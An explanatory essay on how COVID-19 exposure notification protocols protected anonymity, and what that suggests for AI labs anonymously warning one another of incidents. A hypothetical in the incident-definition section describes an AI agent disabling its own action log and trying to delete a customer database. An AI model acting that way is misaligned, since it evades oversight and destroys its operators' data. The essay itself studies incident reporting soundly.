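# COVID-19 exposure notification as a model for anonymous AI incident reporting between competing labs

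## What are exposure notification and AI incident reporting?

Exposure notification warns people that they have been near someone who later tested positive for an infectious disease, without identifying that person. Each phone broadcasts random-looking numbers over Bluetooth, stores the numbers it picks up from nearby phones, and later checks whether any of them came from someone who reported a positive test. Many governments released apps that did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most European countries suspended theirs in the first half of 2022.

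In AI incident reporting, people who know that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm tell someone who can act on it. The aviation and nuclear power industries have run similar schemes for decades.

In both exposure notification and AI incident reporting, whoever holds the useful information may have good reason to keep it private. A patient may not want the neighbours to know about a positive test, and a company may not want its competitors to know that it lost control of its model.

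### Contact tracing, by interview and by phone

Before phone apps, a health worker traced contacts by calling the patient, asking whom they had met, and calling those people in turn. In early 2020, this soon became more work than the staff could handle. *SAGE 8 minutes* (2020), the record of a meeting of the UK government's scientific advisers, shows that on 18 February, when the country had nine confirmed cases, Public Health England could cope with five new cases a week, which meant getting 800 contacts to isolate. Modelling suggested that capacity could rise to 50 cases a week, but the advisers wanted the agency's operational staff to test that assumption. In March the country seems to have stopped widespread tracing altogether, as ITV News reported in *Widespread contact tracing of coronavirus patients was stopped* (2020). This is plausible given the labour involved. *Predicting Public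 Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey paper from Singapore, gives a figure of about 12 hours of tracing for each positive case.

Interviews also miss people. A patient cannot name a stranger who sat nearby on the train, as Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, and may struggle to list even the acquaintances they met in the past two weeks. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* reports that tracers in 14 locations obtained no contacts for two-thirds of confirmed cases between June and October of that year. That figure includes both patients who named nobody and patients whom the tracers never reached, so it is weak evidence about patients' memory, but in both cases the tracers could not warn the contacts.

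Manual contact tracing was also slow. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant et al., 2020) examined 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other. On average, the second person was infected 5.0 days after the first, while symptoms took 5.5 days to appear. The paper estimated that in 37% of the pairs, the first person passed on the virus before having symptoms. Its broader model put the share at 47% of all transmission, but with an interval from 11% to 58%, so the exact figure is uncertain. By the time a patient had fallen ill, been tested and been interviewed, some contacts could already be infecting others. An app that warned contacts as soon as a positive test came back would save days.

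Anyone building such an app had to decide where the *matching* should happen. Matching means finding that two parties hold the same item, in this case an *ephemeral identifier*, a number that a phone broadcasts for a few minutes before replacing it with another.

In a *centralised* design, a server does the matching. Singapore's BlueTrace pioneered this approach. The server issues each phone's ephemeral identifiers and records whom they belong to. When a user tests positive, their phone uploads the identifiers it has received from nearby phones, and the server looks up the owners, who then get a warning. In ROBERT, a design from research institutes in France and Germany, phones check their own status with the server rather than wait for a warning, but the server still works out who was exposed.

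In a *decentralised* design, the phones do the matching. Each phone makes its own identifiers from a secret key. When Alice tests positive, her phone uploads the key behind the identifiers it has *sent*, and every other phone downloads that key, recomputes her identifiers and looks for them in its own memory. If Bob's phone finds a match, it warns him without reporting the match to the server. DP-3T, published by Troncoso and colleagues, works this way. Google and Apple then built a very similar scheme into their phones' operating systems, and it became the basis of more than 40 national and regional apps.

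The main argument for the decentralised route is that it limits what the server can learn. With a centralised server, Alice's upload lists the people she met and when, including people who never fall ill. Together, uploads from many patients show who knows whom. As an example of the danger, *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022) cites Singapore, where the police obtained access to the app's databases for law enforcement.

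This comparison comes from DP-3T's own designers, and not everyone accepted it. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), drawing partly on an analysis by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, argues that decentralisation creates new ways to attack privacy, and that DP-3T protects the person warned better than the person infected. In the DP-3T white paper, Troncoso and colleagues concede that in either kind of system a technically skilled user can sometimes work out which acquaintance might be infected, and that centralised designs are better at hiding when and how often the two of them met. This objection matters more for AI labs than it did for most phone users, because a lab that reports its own failure is in the position of Alice, the infected user, who has the weaker protection.

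### What counts as an AI incident

The AI field has not settled on a definition of "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews 54 articles, laws and other documents on the subject. Some definitions count only events after a model's release, some exclude cases where no harm followed, and one includes events where the AI did some good. Wei and Heim's working definitions, borrowed largely from safety engineering, describe four stages in the development of a danger.

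An AI agent might be able to switch off the log of its own actions. That ability is a *hazard*, a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. Testers might find it before the agent is put to use. Once a company sets the agent to work on live servers, the hazard becomes a *situation*, which Wei and Heim describe as an incident waiting to happen. If the agent then switches off the log and tries to delete a customer database, but an unrelated permissions error stops it, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the deletion goes through, it is a *harm event*. Wei and Heim use "incident" only for near misses and harm events, and call hazards and situations "issues". A dangerous ability found in testing is therefore not an incident by their definition, although a rival lab with a similar model would presumably want to know about it.

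In other fields, most reported incidents are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harm event. Whether the ratios are similar in AI is unknown. Near misses are also the events that outsiders are least likely to see. A harm event usually has a victim who may complain, sue or talk to a journalist, but other labs will hear of a near miss inside a lab only if that lab decides to tell them.

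### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body, and the companies in its sharing scheme are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Forum uses *information sharing* to mean a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Information flows in all directions, whether or not something has gone wrong, and the exchange depends heavily on trust. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets a set threshold. It is one-way and usually required by a law or an agreement. *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering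 from it, mostly by the affected company's own staff and often under time pressure.

The Forum wants to keep the first two apart because labs will tell each other less about problems if doing so can trigger a duty to tell a regulator. It also argues that near misses should generally be shared voluntarily and not fall under mandatory reporting. Its member companies would have to file the mandatory reports, so one would expect them to favour narrow duties. But Wei and Heim reach a similar position on near misses based on other industries, where near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary and the literature agrees that nobody should punish a company or a worker for reporting one.

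By these definitions, a lab that warns its competitors about its own failure is sharing information, even if everyone calls the message a report.

Wei and Heim offer a more detailed scheme. They studied nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and dams, and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system faces. The right-hand column applies their scheme to labs that voluntarily warn one another.

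| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim's scheme | Labs warning one another |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Companies on both sides |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Mainly safety and security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Any, but especially what outsiders cannot see |
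| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Anonymous, if possible |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Sharing with trusted parties |

The rows are connected. A scheme for learning needs people to come forward, but a scheme for accountability may fine them when they do. This is why Wei and Heim found few systems that attempt both.

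The second row is an odd fit because companies don't report directly to each other in any of the seven kinds of reporting system that Wei and Heim list as existing in practice. In the closest kind, which Wei and Heim describe as rare, companies report to a central industry group. The anonymity row also has little support. Of the 30 academic and policy articles on AI incident reporting that they reviewed, 21 did not discuss whether the reporter would be anonymous.

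### Who knows the sender

An *open* report shows its sender's name to everyone who receives it. With a *confidential* report, the recipient knows who sent it but does not pass the name on. With an *anonymous* report, not even the recipient knows who sent it. Wei and Heim group "de-identified" reports, from which the recipient removes the name, with anonymous ones. Between competitors it seems safer to treat them as confidential, because the recipient holds the name for a while, as NASA does with pilots' reports, and a court order or a leak could expose it during that time.

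The reporter may be an employee worried about the boss, or a company worried about regulators, lawsuits, customers and rivals. An employee may also report against the company's wishes, which overlaps with whistleblowing, a subject with its own law and literature. When labs warn one another, the companies themselves choose to report, and Wei and Heim found little written about what anonymity does for companies. Most of the mandatory schemes they examined are open or confidential, rather than anonymous, when the reporter is an organisation. Their evidence on fear of exposure comes largely from individuals. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court. They also note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and that investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions.

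Leaving the sender's name off a message does not make it anonymous, because its contents can narrow down who sent it. In a block of thirty flats with a complaints box, someone leaves an unsigned note about noise on the third-floor landing. Only the six households on that floor would hear it, so the sender is one of six. Those six are the note's *anonymity set*, the group of possible senders among whom the real one cannot be singled out. A second note complains about the bicycle room. Five households have a key to it, so that sender is one of five.

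Now suppose both notes are in the same purple ink. The caretaker can tell that one household wrote both, and if only one household lives on the third floor and has a bicycle key, the caretaker can identify it. Neither note was enough to identify the sender, but the matching ink let the caretaker combine them. Two messages are *unlinkable* when an observer cannot tell whether they came from the same sender. Phones in an exposure notification system keep changing their ephemeral identifiers to make them unlinkable. Troncoso and colleagues explain that nobody can link one identifier to the next without the secret key.

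The pool of possible senders is much smaller among AI labs. If one of the six companies in the Forum's scheme sends the others an unsigned warning, each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. A detail about the product involved might narrow those to two.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second among the field's security priorities. The panel was small, and it considered security rather than AI safety as a whole. The paper describes how a failure that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. Among other projects, it suggests privacy-preserving methods that would let labs share the details of an incident without exposing proprietary information about their models.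 A further problem is how labs could warn one another without revealing which of them failed. Exposure notification tried to solve the equivalent problem for people who tested positive.

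## How can phone identifiers be unlinkable and still be matched?

Alice's phone has to broadcast numbers that a stranger cannot connect with one another or with her, but that other phones can recognise once she publishes the key used to generate them. DP-3T and the Google-Apple scheme both do this by computing the numbers from the key with a special kind of function.

A *pseudorandom function* takes a key and an input, such as the time of day, and always gives the same output for the same pair. Without the key, nobody can distinguish its outputs from random numbers, even after seeing many of them.

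*Privacy-Preserving Automated Exposure Notification* (Canetti, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that identifiers made this way are unlinkable until their owner uploads the key. In the proof, an attacker chooses a list of times and receives one identifier for each. The attacker must then say whether a single phone made them all with one key or each came from a different key. Anyone who could do this reliably could also tell the function's outputs from random numbers, which a pseudorandom function prevents. The proof covers only the identifiers, not physical clues such as signal strength, which might let someone with several antennas follow a phone down a street.

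A phone can also be tracked through the Bluetooth device address included in every broadcast. If the address stays the same while the identifier changes, an observer can connect the old identifier to the new one. *Component-Based Comparison of Privacy-First Exposure Notification Protocols* (Daw, 2020) describes this as an address carryover attack. To prevent it, Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) requires phones to change both at once, at random intervals of between 10 and 20 minutes. But Troncoso and colleagues write in their 2022 retrospective that many devices do not change their Bluetooth address at all, which makes them about as easy to track as if they broadcast one fixed number.

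### DP-3T's three designs

The DP-3T white paper describes three protocols. They differ mainly in how many identifiers a phone makes from one secret.

In the *low-cost* design, a phone starts with a random key and replaces it every day with its hash:

```
SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁)
```

Here SKₜ is the key for day t, and H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to reverse. The phone then makes all of the day's identifiers from the day's key:

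```
EphID₁ ‖ EphID₂ ‖ … ‖ EphIDₙ = PRG(PRF(SKₜ, "broadcast key"))
```

PRF is a pseudorandom function, and "broadcast key" is a fixed, public phrase. PRG, a pseudorandom generator, stretches the PRF's output into a long string of bytes, which the phone cuts into 16-byte identifiers. The sign ‖ means "joined end to end". If each identifier lasts 15 minutes, the phone needs 96 a day. It broadcasts them in random order so that an identifier's place in the list does not reveal the time of day.

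Bob's phone stores each identifier it receives, along with the signal strength and the date. Suppose Alice tests positive on Friday and was probably contagious from Tuesday. Her phone uploads only Tuesday's key and its date. Bob's phone hashes that key to get Wednesday's, hashes again for Thursday's and Friday's, then turns each day's key into 96 identifiers and checks whether it has stored any of them. The hash can't be reversed, so nobody can work out Monday's key. Alice's phone then replaces its key with a new random one, because otherwise anyone could keep computing her identifiers the following week.

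This takes only 36 bytes per patient. But the one published key links everything Alice's phone broadcast from Tuesday until the upload, so someone with Bluetooth receivers around town could reconstruct part of her movements on those days. She also can't leave out Wednesday, because that day's key is derived from Tuesday's.

The *unlinkable* design avoids both problems by giving every 15-minute period its own random seed:

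```
EphIDᵢ = LEFTMOST128(H(seedᵢ))
```

The identifier for period i is the first 128 bits of the seed's hash. Bob's phone stores H(EphIDᵢ ‖ i), a hash of the identifier and the number of the period in which it was heard, instead of the identifier itself. If Alice tests positive, she chooses which periods to report. She might leave out Monday morning because she was alone or because she wants to keep her whereabouts private. Her phone uploads the seeds for the other periods. From each seed, the server computes the same hash that Bob's phone would have stored. It adds the hashes for all patients to a *Cuckoo filter*, a compact data structure that lets phones check whether an item belongs to a set without receiving a list of the items. The server publishes a new filter every couple of hours, and Bob's phone tests its stored hashes against it.

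The inner hash prevents other people from uploading Alice's identifier as their own. Anyone near her can receive the identifier, but only her phone has the seed that hashes to it. The outer hash ties the identifier to one period and keeps it hidden even if someone extracts the contents of the filter.

A Cuckoo filter saves space by storing only a short fingerprint of each item, so it sometimes produces a false match. Troncoso and colleagues chose settings that would produce one false match per million users over five years. Even with this saving, the data for five contagious days takes up 2,880 bytes per patient, 80 times as much as in the low-cost design.

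The name "unlinkable" is also slightly too strong. Although the filter sent to the public mixes all the patients together, the server receives Alice's seeds directly from her phone. A dishonest operator could use the timing of the uploads to work out which seeds came from the same person. The white paper suggests that an anonymous communication channel could reduce this risk.

The *hybrid* design is a compromise. The phone picks a random seed for each window of time, such as two or four hours, and expands it into identifiers much as the low-cost design expands a daily key. Outsiders can link a patient's identifiers within a window but not from one window to the next. Alice can leave windows out of her upload, and her phone automatically skips any in which no other phone came close enough to matter.

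Troncoso and colleagues estimated what each design would require of a phone in Germany at the peak of the first wave, when the country had 6,294 new cases in a day. They assumed that each patient reports five days.

| Design | Upload per patient | Daily download per phone | What the public can link | Can the patient leave periods out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 36 bytes | 0.2 MB | Everything from the contagious days | No |
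| Hybrid, 4-hour windows | 480 bytes | 2.9 MB | Identifiers within one window | Yes, by window |
| Unlinkable | 2,880 bytes | 17.3 MB | Nothing beyond a single identifier | Yes, by 15-minute period |

(The upload column counts the data that the server passes on for each patient.)

A download of 17 MB a day is tolerable on home Wi-Fi, but it grows in proportion to the number of cases. The white paper projected that large European countries would stay below about 2,000 cases a day, which later waves far exceeded. At 100,000 cases, each phone would have to download 288 MB a day under the unlinkable design, compared with less than 4 MB under the low-cost design.

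### The Google-Apple key schedule

Google and Apple's scheme is close to the hybrid design with a window of one whole day. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) divides time into ten-minute intervals and numbers them from the start of 1970. The interval that began at midnight (UTC) on 1 May 2020 was number 2,647,152. A phone makes its identifiers in three steps:

```
daily key       =  16 random bytes
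identifier key  =  HKDF(daily key, "EN-RPIK")
identifier      =  AES(identifier key, "EN-RPI" ‖ six zero bytes ‖ interval number)
```

HKDF is a standard method for deriving one key from another, and AES is a widely used cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time. The interval number is only 4 bytes long, so the fixed label and the zeros fill the rest of the block. If Alice's phone changed its identifier at 09:05 on 1 May, it would encrypt the number 2,647,206 and broadcast the 16-byte result. At the next change it would encrypt a slightly higher number, and the result would look completely different.

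The phone derives a second key from the same daily key, using the label "EN-AEMK", and encrypts 4 bytes of metadata with it. Two bytes hold the protocol version and the phone's transmit power, and the other two are spare. Bob's phone needs the transmit power to estimate distance, because a faint signal could come from a distant phone or from a nearby one with a weak transmitter. It can decrypt the metadata only if Alice later publishes her daily key. Encryption presumably also makes tracking harder, since an observer could use a constant, unencrypted power value to link one identifier to the next. The encryption does not prove that the metadata is genuine, so the specification calls for the receiving phone to check that the decrypted values make sense.

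The phone broadcasts the identifier and metadata, 20 bytes in total, about four times a second. Nearby phones listen at least once every five minutes and never need to reply. Günther and Pietrzak (2024), in *Deniability in Automated Contact Tracing*, call such protocols unidirectional and note that they tend to be efficient because the phones don't have to send messages back and forth.

If Alice tests positive and agrees to share her data, her phone uploads the daily keys for the days on which she might have infected others, for example the past 14 days. With each key, it sends the number of the interval in which that key began. Once uploaded, the keys are called *diagnosis keys*. A health authority normally had to approve the upload with a one-time code. The server adds Alice's keys to those from other patients and distributes the whole list. The specification forbids the server to keep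 any metadata from the uploading phones.

Bob's phone then takes each diagnosis key, derives the identifier key and uses it to encrypt all 144 of that day's ten-minute interval numbers. Alice's phone will have broadcast fewer than 144 identifiers, because it changes them about every 15 minutes. But Bob's phone can't determine which intervals hers used, so it computes all of them. If a result matches an identifier in its memory, Bob's phone decrypts the metadata and estimates how close the two phones were.

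The match counts only if Bob's phone received the identifier within two hours of when Alice's phone should have sent it. This window allows for differences between the phones' clocks, but it stops anyone from recording an identifier and rebroadcasting it the next day to cause false alerts. According to Troncoso and colleagues, early versions of the phone software also withheld each day's key until the day was over. If Alice's phone had published its key at noon, anyone could have computed her identifiers for the afternoon and broadcast them. This safeguard was awkward for app developers, because a patient who reported at noon might still infect people that evening. Most apps ended up making a second upload the next day without asking the user again.

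Time limits can also weaken privacy. Suppose Mallory hears an identifier from Alice's phone at three o'clock and immediately posts a hash of it on a public blockchain, which proves that Mallory had it by then. A week later, while Alice's phone still holds that day's key, a court seizes the phone and makes it report a positive test. The court also sets a spare phone's clock back to three o'clock and plays it the recorded identifier. If the spare phone gives an alert, the identifier was Alice's, and the two-hour limit means that Mallory cannot have recorded it much before one o'clock. Günther and Pietrzak proved that this is unavoidable in any decentralised protocol with one-way broadcasts. A protocol that blocks old recordings more tightly lets a malicious contact prove more precisely when a meeting took place.

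### From a permanent key to random daily keys

The first draft of the scheme, Google's *Contact Tracing Cryptography Specification* (2020), did not use random daily keys. Each phone generated one permanent 32-byte *tracing key* and derived every day's key from it:

```
daily key = HKDF(tracing key, "CT-DTK" ‖ day number)
```

In the first draft, the tracing key never left the phone. A patient uploaded only the daily keys for the relevant days, and because HKDF is one-way, nobody could use those to compute the tracing key or the keys for other days. The public could therefore link a patient's identifiers only within a single day, as in the final version.

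Version 1.1 of the specification, dated 23 April 2020, limited the damage that someone could do by getting into a phone. Before then, a thief who stole the phone's tracing key could compute every identifier that the phone had ever broadcast or would broadcast, and compare them with recordings of Bluetooth traffic. Version 1.1 dropped the tracing key. Each phone now generates a new random key every day and stores 14 of them, so a thief gets about two weeks of identifiers. The revision notes record only that the keys are "no longer derived". Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Boost Privacy Protections for Contact-Tracing Tool* (2020) reported on 24 April that the companies had presented the change, along with the encryption of Bluetooth data, as a way to make it harder for hackers to identify people.

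DP-3T's low-cost design falls between the two. A thief who takes today's key from the phone can compute all later keys by hashing, but cannot recover earlier ones that the phone has already deleted. Some protocols of this kind generate a fresh key for each period and others link each key to the one before, which Canetti and colleagues treat as the most important difference among them. Fresh keys limit the damage from a theft and let patients leave out individual days, but they take up more space. Fourteen diagnosis keys with their interval numbers take 280 bytes, compared with 36 bytes for the low-cost design, though 280 bytes is still very little.

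### Twenty million candidates

A phone that checks millions of numbers against those in its memory might occasionally find a false match.

Suppose that 10,000 people report on the same day and each uploads 14 daily keys. That makes 140,000 diagnosis keys. Every key yields 144 candidate identifiers, so Bob's phone has to check

```
10,000 × 14 × 144 = 20,160,000 candidates
```

The download is small because the server sends only keys, and the phone computes the candidate identifiers from them. At 20 bytes each, 140,000 keys with their interval numbers take up 2.8 MB, whereas a list of all the candidates would take up about 323 MB. The computation isn't much of a burden either. Canetti and colleagues cite a speed of 6 GB per second for AES on an iPhone X. At that speed, the phone could produce all 20 million candidates in about a twentieth of a second. Deriving the identifier keys and looking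 up the results would take additional time.

For the number of identifiers in Bob's memory, the DP-3T white paper offers a deliberately high estimate of 140,000 over 14 days. (That this equals the number of diagnosis keys is a coincidence.) Bob would have to be near 100 people in every quarter of an hour, day and night, for two weeks. The phone can look up each candidate in an index, but for the odds of an accident, what matters is the number of pairs that could coincide:

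```
20,160,000 × 140,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹² pairs
```

An identifier has 16 bytes, or 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible values, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chance that any of the pairs match by accident is therefore at most about

```
2.8 × 10¹² ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁷
```

If a billion phones each made this check every day for a century, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 3 in 10 trillion. The two-hour rule lowers that chance further because it excludes most of the pairs.

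False alerts had other causes. A match shows only that Bob's phone received a number that came from Alice's phone, perhaps through a wall or because someone relayed it. The phone has to estimate from the signal whether the two of them were close enough for long enough to pass on a virus.

### Hiding which identifier matched

In all the designs so far, the software that finds a match can also identify which of its stored identifiers matched. If it recorded when it received that identifier, it can determine when the contact happened. Google and Apple's operating systems give the app only the day of the contact, but the exact time is still on the phone.

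Canetti and colleagues proposed a protocol called CleverParrot that hides the time cryptographically. It reverses the direction of the upload: Alice reports a disguised version of what her phone *heard*, not the keys behind what it sent. Bob's phone has a secret number s and at time t broadcasts

```
c = H(t)ˢ
```

Alice's phone stores c and t. If she tests positive, it picks a new random number r for each stored broadcast and uploads the pair

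```
u = H(t)ʳ     v = cʳ
```

Bob's phone downloads every pair and checks whether uˢ = v. If c was one of its own broadcasts, both sides equal H(t) raised to the power r × s, so the check succeeds. The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where, as far as anyone knows, it is infeasible to recover the exponent from the result. To everyone else the pair looks random. Even Bob's phone cannot tell which of its broadcasts lies behind a match, so all it gets is the number of matches for each secret it has used. (Bob could cheat by changing s every minute, since each match would then point to a particular minute.)

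Canetti and colleagues estimate that, with 1,000 new cases a day, this protocol would require each phone to download 1.8 GB and compute for about 12 minutes every day. Their simpler protocol, which publishes keys much as Google and Apple's does, would require a 180 KB download and less than a second of computation.

### The two conditions for matching

All of these protocols depend on two conditions. The identifiers must be unguessable, and both phones must hold them before anyone reports.

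To see why the first matters, imagine an app that broadcast a hash of its owner's phone number, and a server that published the hashes of everyone who tested positive. A hash can't be reversed, but an attacker could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and see which results were on the list. At the AES speed given above, an iPhone X could work through ten billion inputs in about half a minute. Trying every possible 128-bit identifier at that speed would take about 3 × 10²² years. Troncoso and colleagues rely on the same argument for their Cuckoo filter, which anyone may download and test with guesses.

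Hashing protects a value only if there are too many possible values for an attacker to try them all. It would do little to hide the date of an incident at an AI lab, or the type of failure if there are only a few hundred types.

The second condition is easier to overlook because the phones meet it without anyone noticing. When Alice sits down next to Bob on the train, her phone sends his a random number that hardly anyone else will receive. The diagnosis key she publishes a week later is useful to Bob only because his phone already has that number. If he had switched Bluetooth off, he could still download the key, but he would learn nothing from it.

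Exposure notification also cannot connect two people whose phones were never in range of each other, however similar their cases are. Two guests may catch the virus at the same wedding, one in the afternoon and the other in the evening, and never be matched. The designers of DP-3T accepted this limit because detecting places where infections cluster would have meant collecting location data. Two AI labs whose models fail in the same way are more like the wedding guests than like Alice and Bob, since neither has received a random number from the other.

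Once Alice's key is public, anyone can compute her identifiers, so having one no longer shows that a phone was near hers. Phones using DP-3T therefore ignore any match with an identifier they heard after the server published the key.

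## What could still be learned about the people who reported?

Once Alice's key is public, anyone who recorded identifiers around town, with times and places, can pick out the ones from her phone. They then have a list of places that one infected person visited, though not her name. The list covers all her contagious days under DP-3T's low-cost design, but only one day at a time under Google and Apple's scheme and a few hours under the hybrid design. The public can't make such a list under the unlinkable design.

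A longer list makes it easier to work out who the patient is. Troncoso and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns that the infected person near her at 10:11 was also near her at 14:14. Suppose she was in a train carriage with 40 people at 10:11 and in a shop with 30 at 14:14. Either crowd alone would hide the patient fairly well, but perhaps only one person was in both. If the identifiers couldn't be linked, she would know that someone infected was nearby both times, but not that it was the same person.

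### Six receivers in Darmstadt

Baumgärtner, Dmitrienko and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this in the centre of Darmstadt, a German city of about 160,000 people. They placed ordinary smartphones as receivers at six sites: a residential area, the city hall, a police station, a clinic with a pharmacy, a pub, and a spot outside a head shop and a bookmaker. Each could pick up signals from up to six metres away. Two test users followed set routes through the city. Their phones ran a simulator of the Google-Apple scheme, because only government health institutions could use the real one.

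The recorded identifiers looked random. The researchers simulated a positive test for each user and used the uploaded keys to sort the recordings into two routes. The first user left the residential area, passed the clinic, police station, city hall and pub, and returned. The second went from the city hall to the pub, then to the head shop and bookmaker. The timestamps showed how long each user stayed at each place, and that the two left the city hall and arrived at the pub at about the same time.

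The reconstruction worked, but the conclusions Baumgärtner and colleagues drew from it are less certain. They suggest that the first user lives near the residential receiver and may have health and legal problems, and that the two users probably know each other. The guesses about the home and the acquaintance are reasonable, but a receiver outside a police station also picks up people who are just walking past. Neither user was a real patient, and the researchers did not link the routes to names. They also found that they could record identifiers from Germany's official Corona-Warn-App just as easily.

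Because Google and Apple's keys change daily, an attacker should be able to trace a person's route for only one day at a time. Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that an attacker could often still link the days, since most people travel between the same home and workplace. That is plausible, but their experiment consisted of two short walks and could not show it.

Their figures for a whole city are also theoretical estimates. Covering Darmstadt at 100-metre intervals would take 12,200 receivers. They estimate that an attacker could follow a large share of the city's traffic with between 395 and 465, placed at tram stops, railway stations and busy squares and along bus routes and main roads. Even then, the attacker would get routes only for people who tested positive and chose to report.

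### Would anyone go to the trouble?

Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, think that a typical attacker would not profile patients (*Privacy Guarantees of BLE Contact Tracing*, 2021). They argue that profiling takes many receivers, access to the published keys (which the app normally hides from its user) and outside information such as surveillance footage. They also expect identification to become less precise as the number of profiles grows.

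A study of Virginia's app, COVIDWISE, ran experiments on real phones. Over three days, an Android phone collected about 11,000 pairs of Bluetooth addresses and identifiers from two iPhones. The address and the identifier always changed together, so neither could be used to link broadcasts from before and after a change. This is good evidence for those iPhones, but the test did not include an Android phone as a sender. The result also doesn't apply to people who have reported, because their published keys link their identifiers even when the Bluetooth address changes.

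The argument from cost is weaker if the attacker can use other people's phones as receivers. App makers often include code from advertising and analytics companies, and that code gets the same permissions as the rest of the app. Dehaye and Reardon (2020), in *Proximity Tracing in an Ecosystem of Surveillance Capitalism*, found that nearly one in twenty of the Android apps they sampled had the permissions needed to collect Bluetooth signals along with the phone's location. They then ran these apps on a test phone and fed it signals from simulated devices, including one that imitated an exposure notification broadcast.

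A handful of the apps passed the signals on, and all of these contained the same library, which Dehaye and Reardon traced to a company called X-Mode. One of these apps, a video converter with more than 100 million installations, sent the addresses of all the imaginary devices to an outside server, together with the phone's precise location. In another app, the library also sent the contents of one type of broadcast.

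Dehaye and Reardon showed that a commercial network capable of collecting this data already existed, and that its operator could be in a different country from the patients. They had no evidence that anyone had used the data against exposure notification. Their tests were on Android. Ahmed and colleagues found that on iPhones, other apps received only zeros in place of the exposure notification identifiers, which would stop this kind of collection.

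### When Bob has met only one person

A user can sometimes identify who reported without any receivers. Suppose that Bob works from home and that the only person he has been near in the past two weeks is Alice, his piano teacher. If his phone warns him of an exposure, he knows that Alice has tested positive, because the anonymity set contains only her.

Better cryptography can't fix this. Every exposure notification system has to tell Bob whether he was exposed, and Troncoso and colleagues acknowledge that this single bit can be enough to identify someone. This is true whether the matching happens on a server or on the phone. Hiding the time of the match, as CleverParrot does, doesn't help either, because Bob doesn't need to know the time. A system could give Alice some deniability only by sometimes failing to warn Bob or sometimes warning him falsely. The problem gets worse when fewer people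 could have reported, which matters for AI because the field has few leading labs.

An attacker who meets many people could still narrow down who reported by registering many accounts and using each for only a short time. A warning on one account would then point to the few people who were nearby while it was in use. This is a form of *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. In a decentralised system, the attacker doesn't need the extra accounts, because a modified app can record when each identifier arrived and compare it with the published keys.

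In *Centralized or Decentralized?*, Vaudenay (2020) considers the ability to detect attacks an important difference between centralised and decentralised systems. The operator of a centralised server can audit accounts and may notice someone who registers hundreds, but nobody can detect a phone in a decentralised system that only receives other phones' broadcasts and records more about them than it should.

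Troncoso and colleagues try to narrow down who could identify a patient, Alice, from an exposure alert. They argue that her family and friends will usually hear about her diagnosis from her, and that strangers who see her once have no name to attach to the alert. That leaves people who share a routine with her, such as passengers on the same daily bus. This seems right for many patients, but it assumes that Alice wants her friends to know. Elsewhere in the white paper, they recognise that people in a small community may not want their neighbours to find out through the app.

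Under the hybrid and unlinkable designs, Alice could leave the time of Bob's piano lesson out of her upload. Bob would then not learn that she is ill, but he also wouldn't get a warning that he may have caught the virus from her.

### Vaudenay's critique and DP-3T's answers

Vaudenay (2020) raised many of these problems in *Analysis of DP3T*, five days after DP-3T released its first white paper on 3 April 2020. He describes several people who might identify a patient. A user who receives an alert could look through the phone's records and remember who was there at the time. A paparazzo could record a celebrity's identifier from a distance and wait for the matching key to be published. A hobbyist could write an unofficial app that records the place, time and circumstances of each encounter, and a group of hobbyists could pool their notes to find the sick, which Vaudenay calls a militia attack.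 A single recorded identifier may be enough, since the published key will match it.

Reporting can also expose other people. If Bob gets an alert as soon as Carol's key is published, anyone who knows both facts can guess that the two of them met. And every phone holds about two weeks of received identifiers, which the police, an employer or a violent husband might force its owner to reveal.

These arguments are based on the design, not on field results. Vaudenay does report a quick scan of an apartment building, in which about 10% of the Bluetooth devices were explicitly identifiable. Some broadcast a name such as "iPhone of Serge". But this is a general weakness of Bluetooth that exposure notification apps did not cause.

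In April, Vaudenay concluded that decentralisation created more privacy threats than it solved. In his more even-handed May paper, he argues that centralised systems endanger the anonymity of all users, especially if the authority is malicious, while decentralised systems endanger the anonymity of diagnosed people and allow anyone to carry out the attack. He declines to say which is worse, but he accuses DP-3T's members of exaggerating the dangers of centralised systems and playing down the attacks on their own system.

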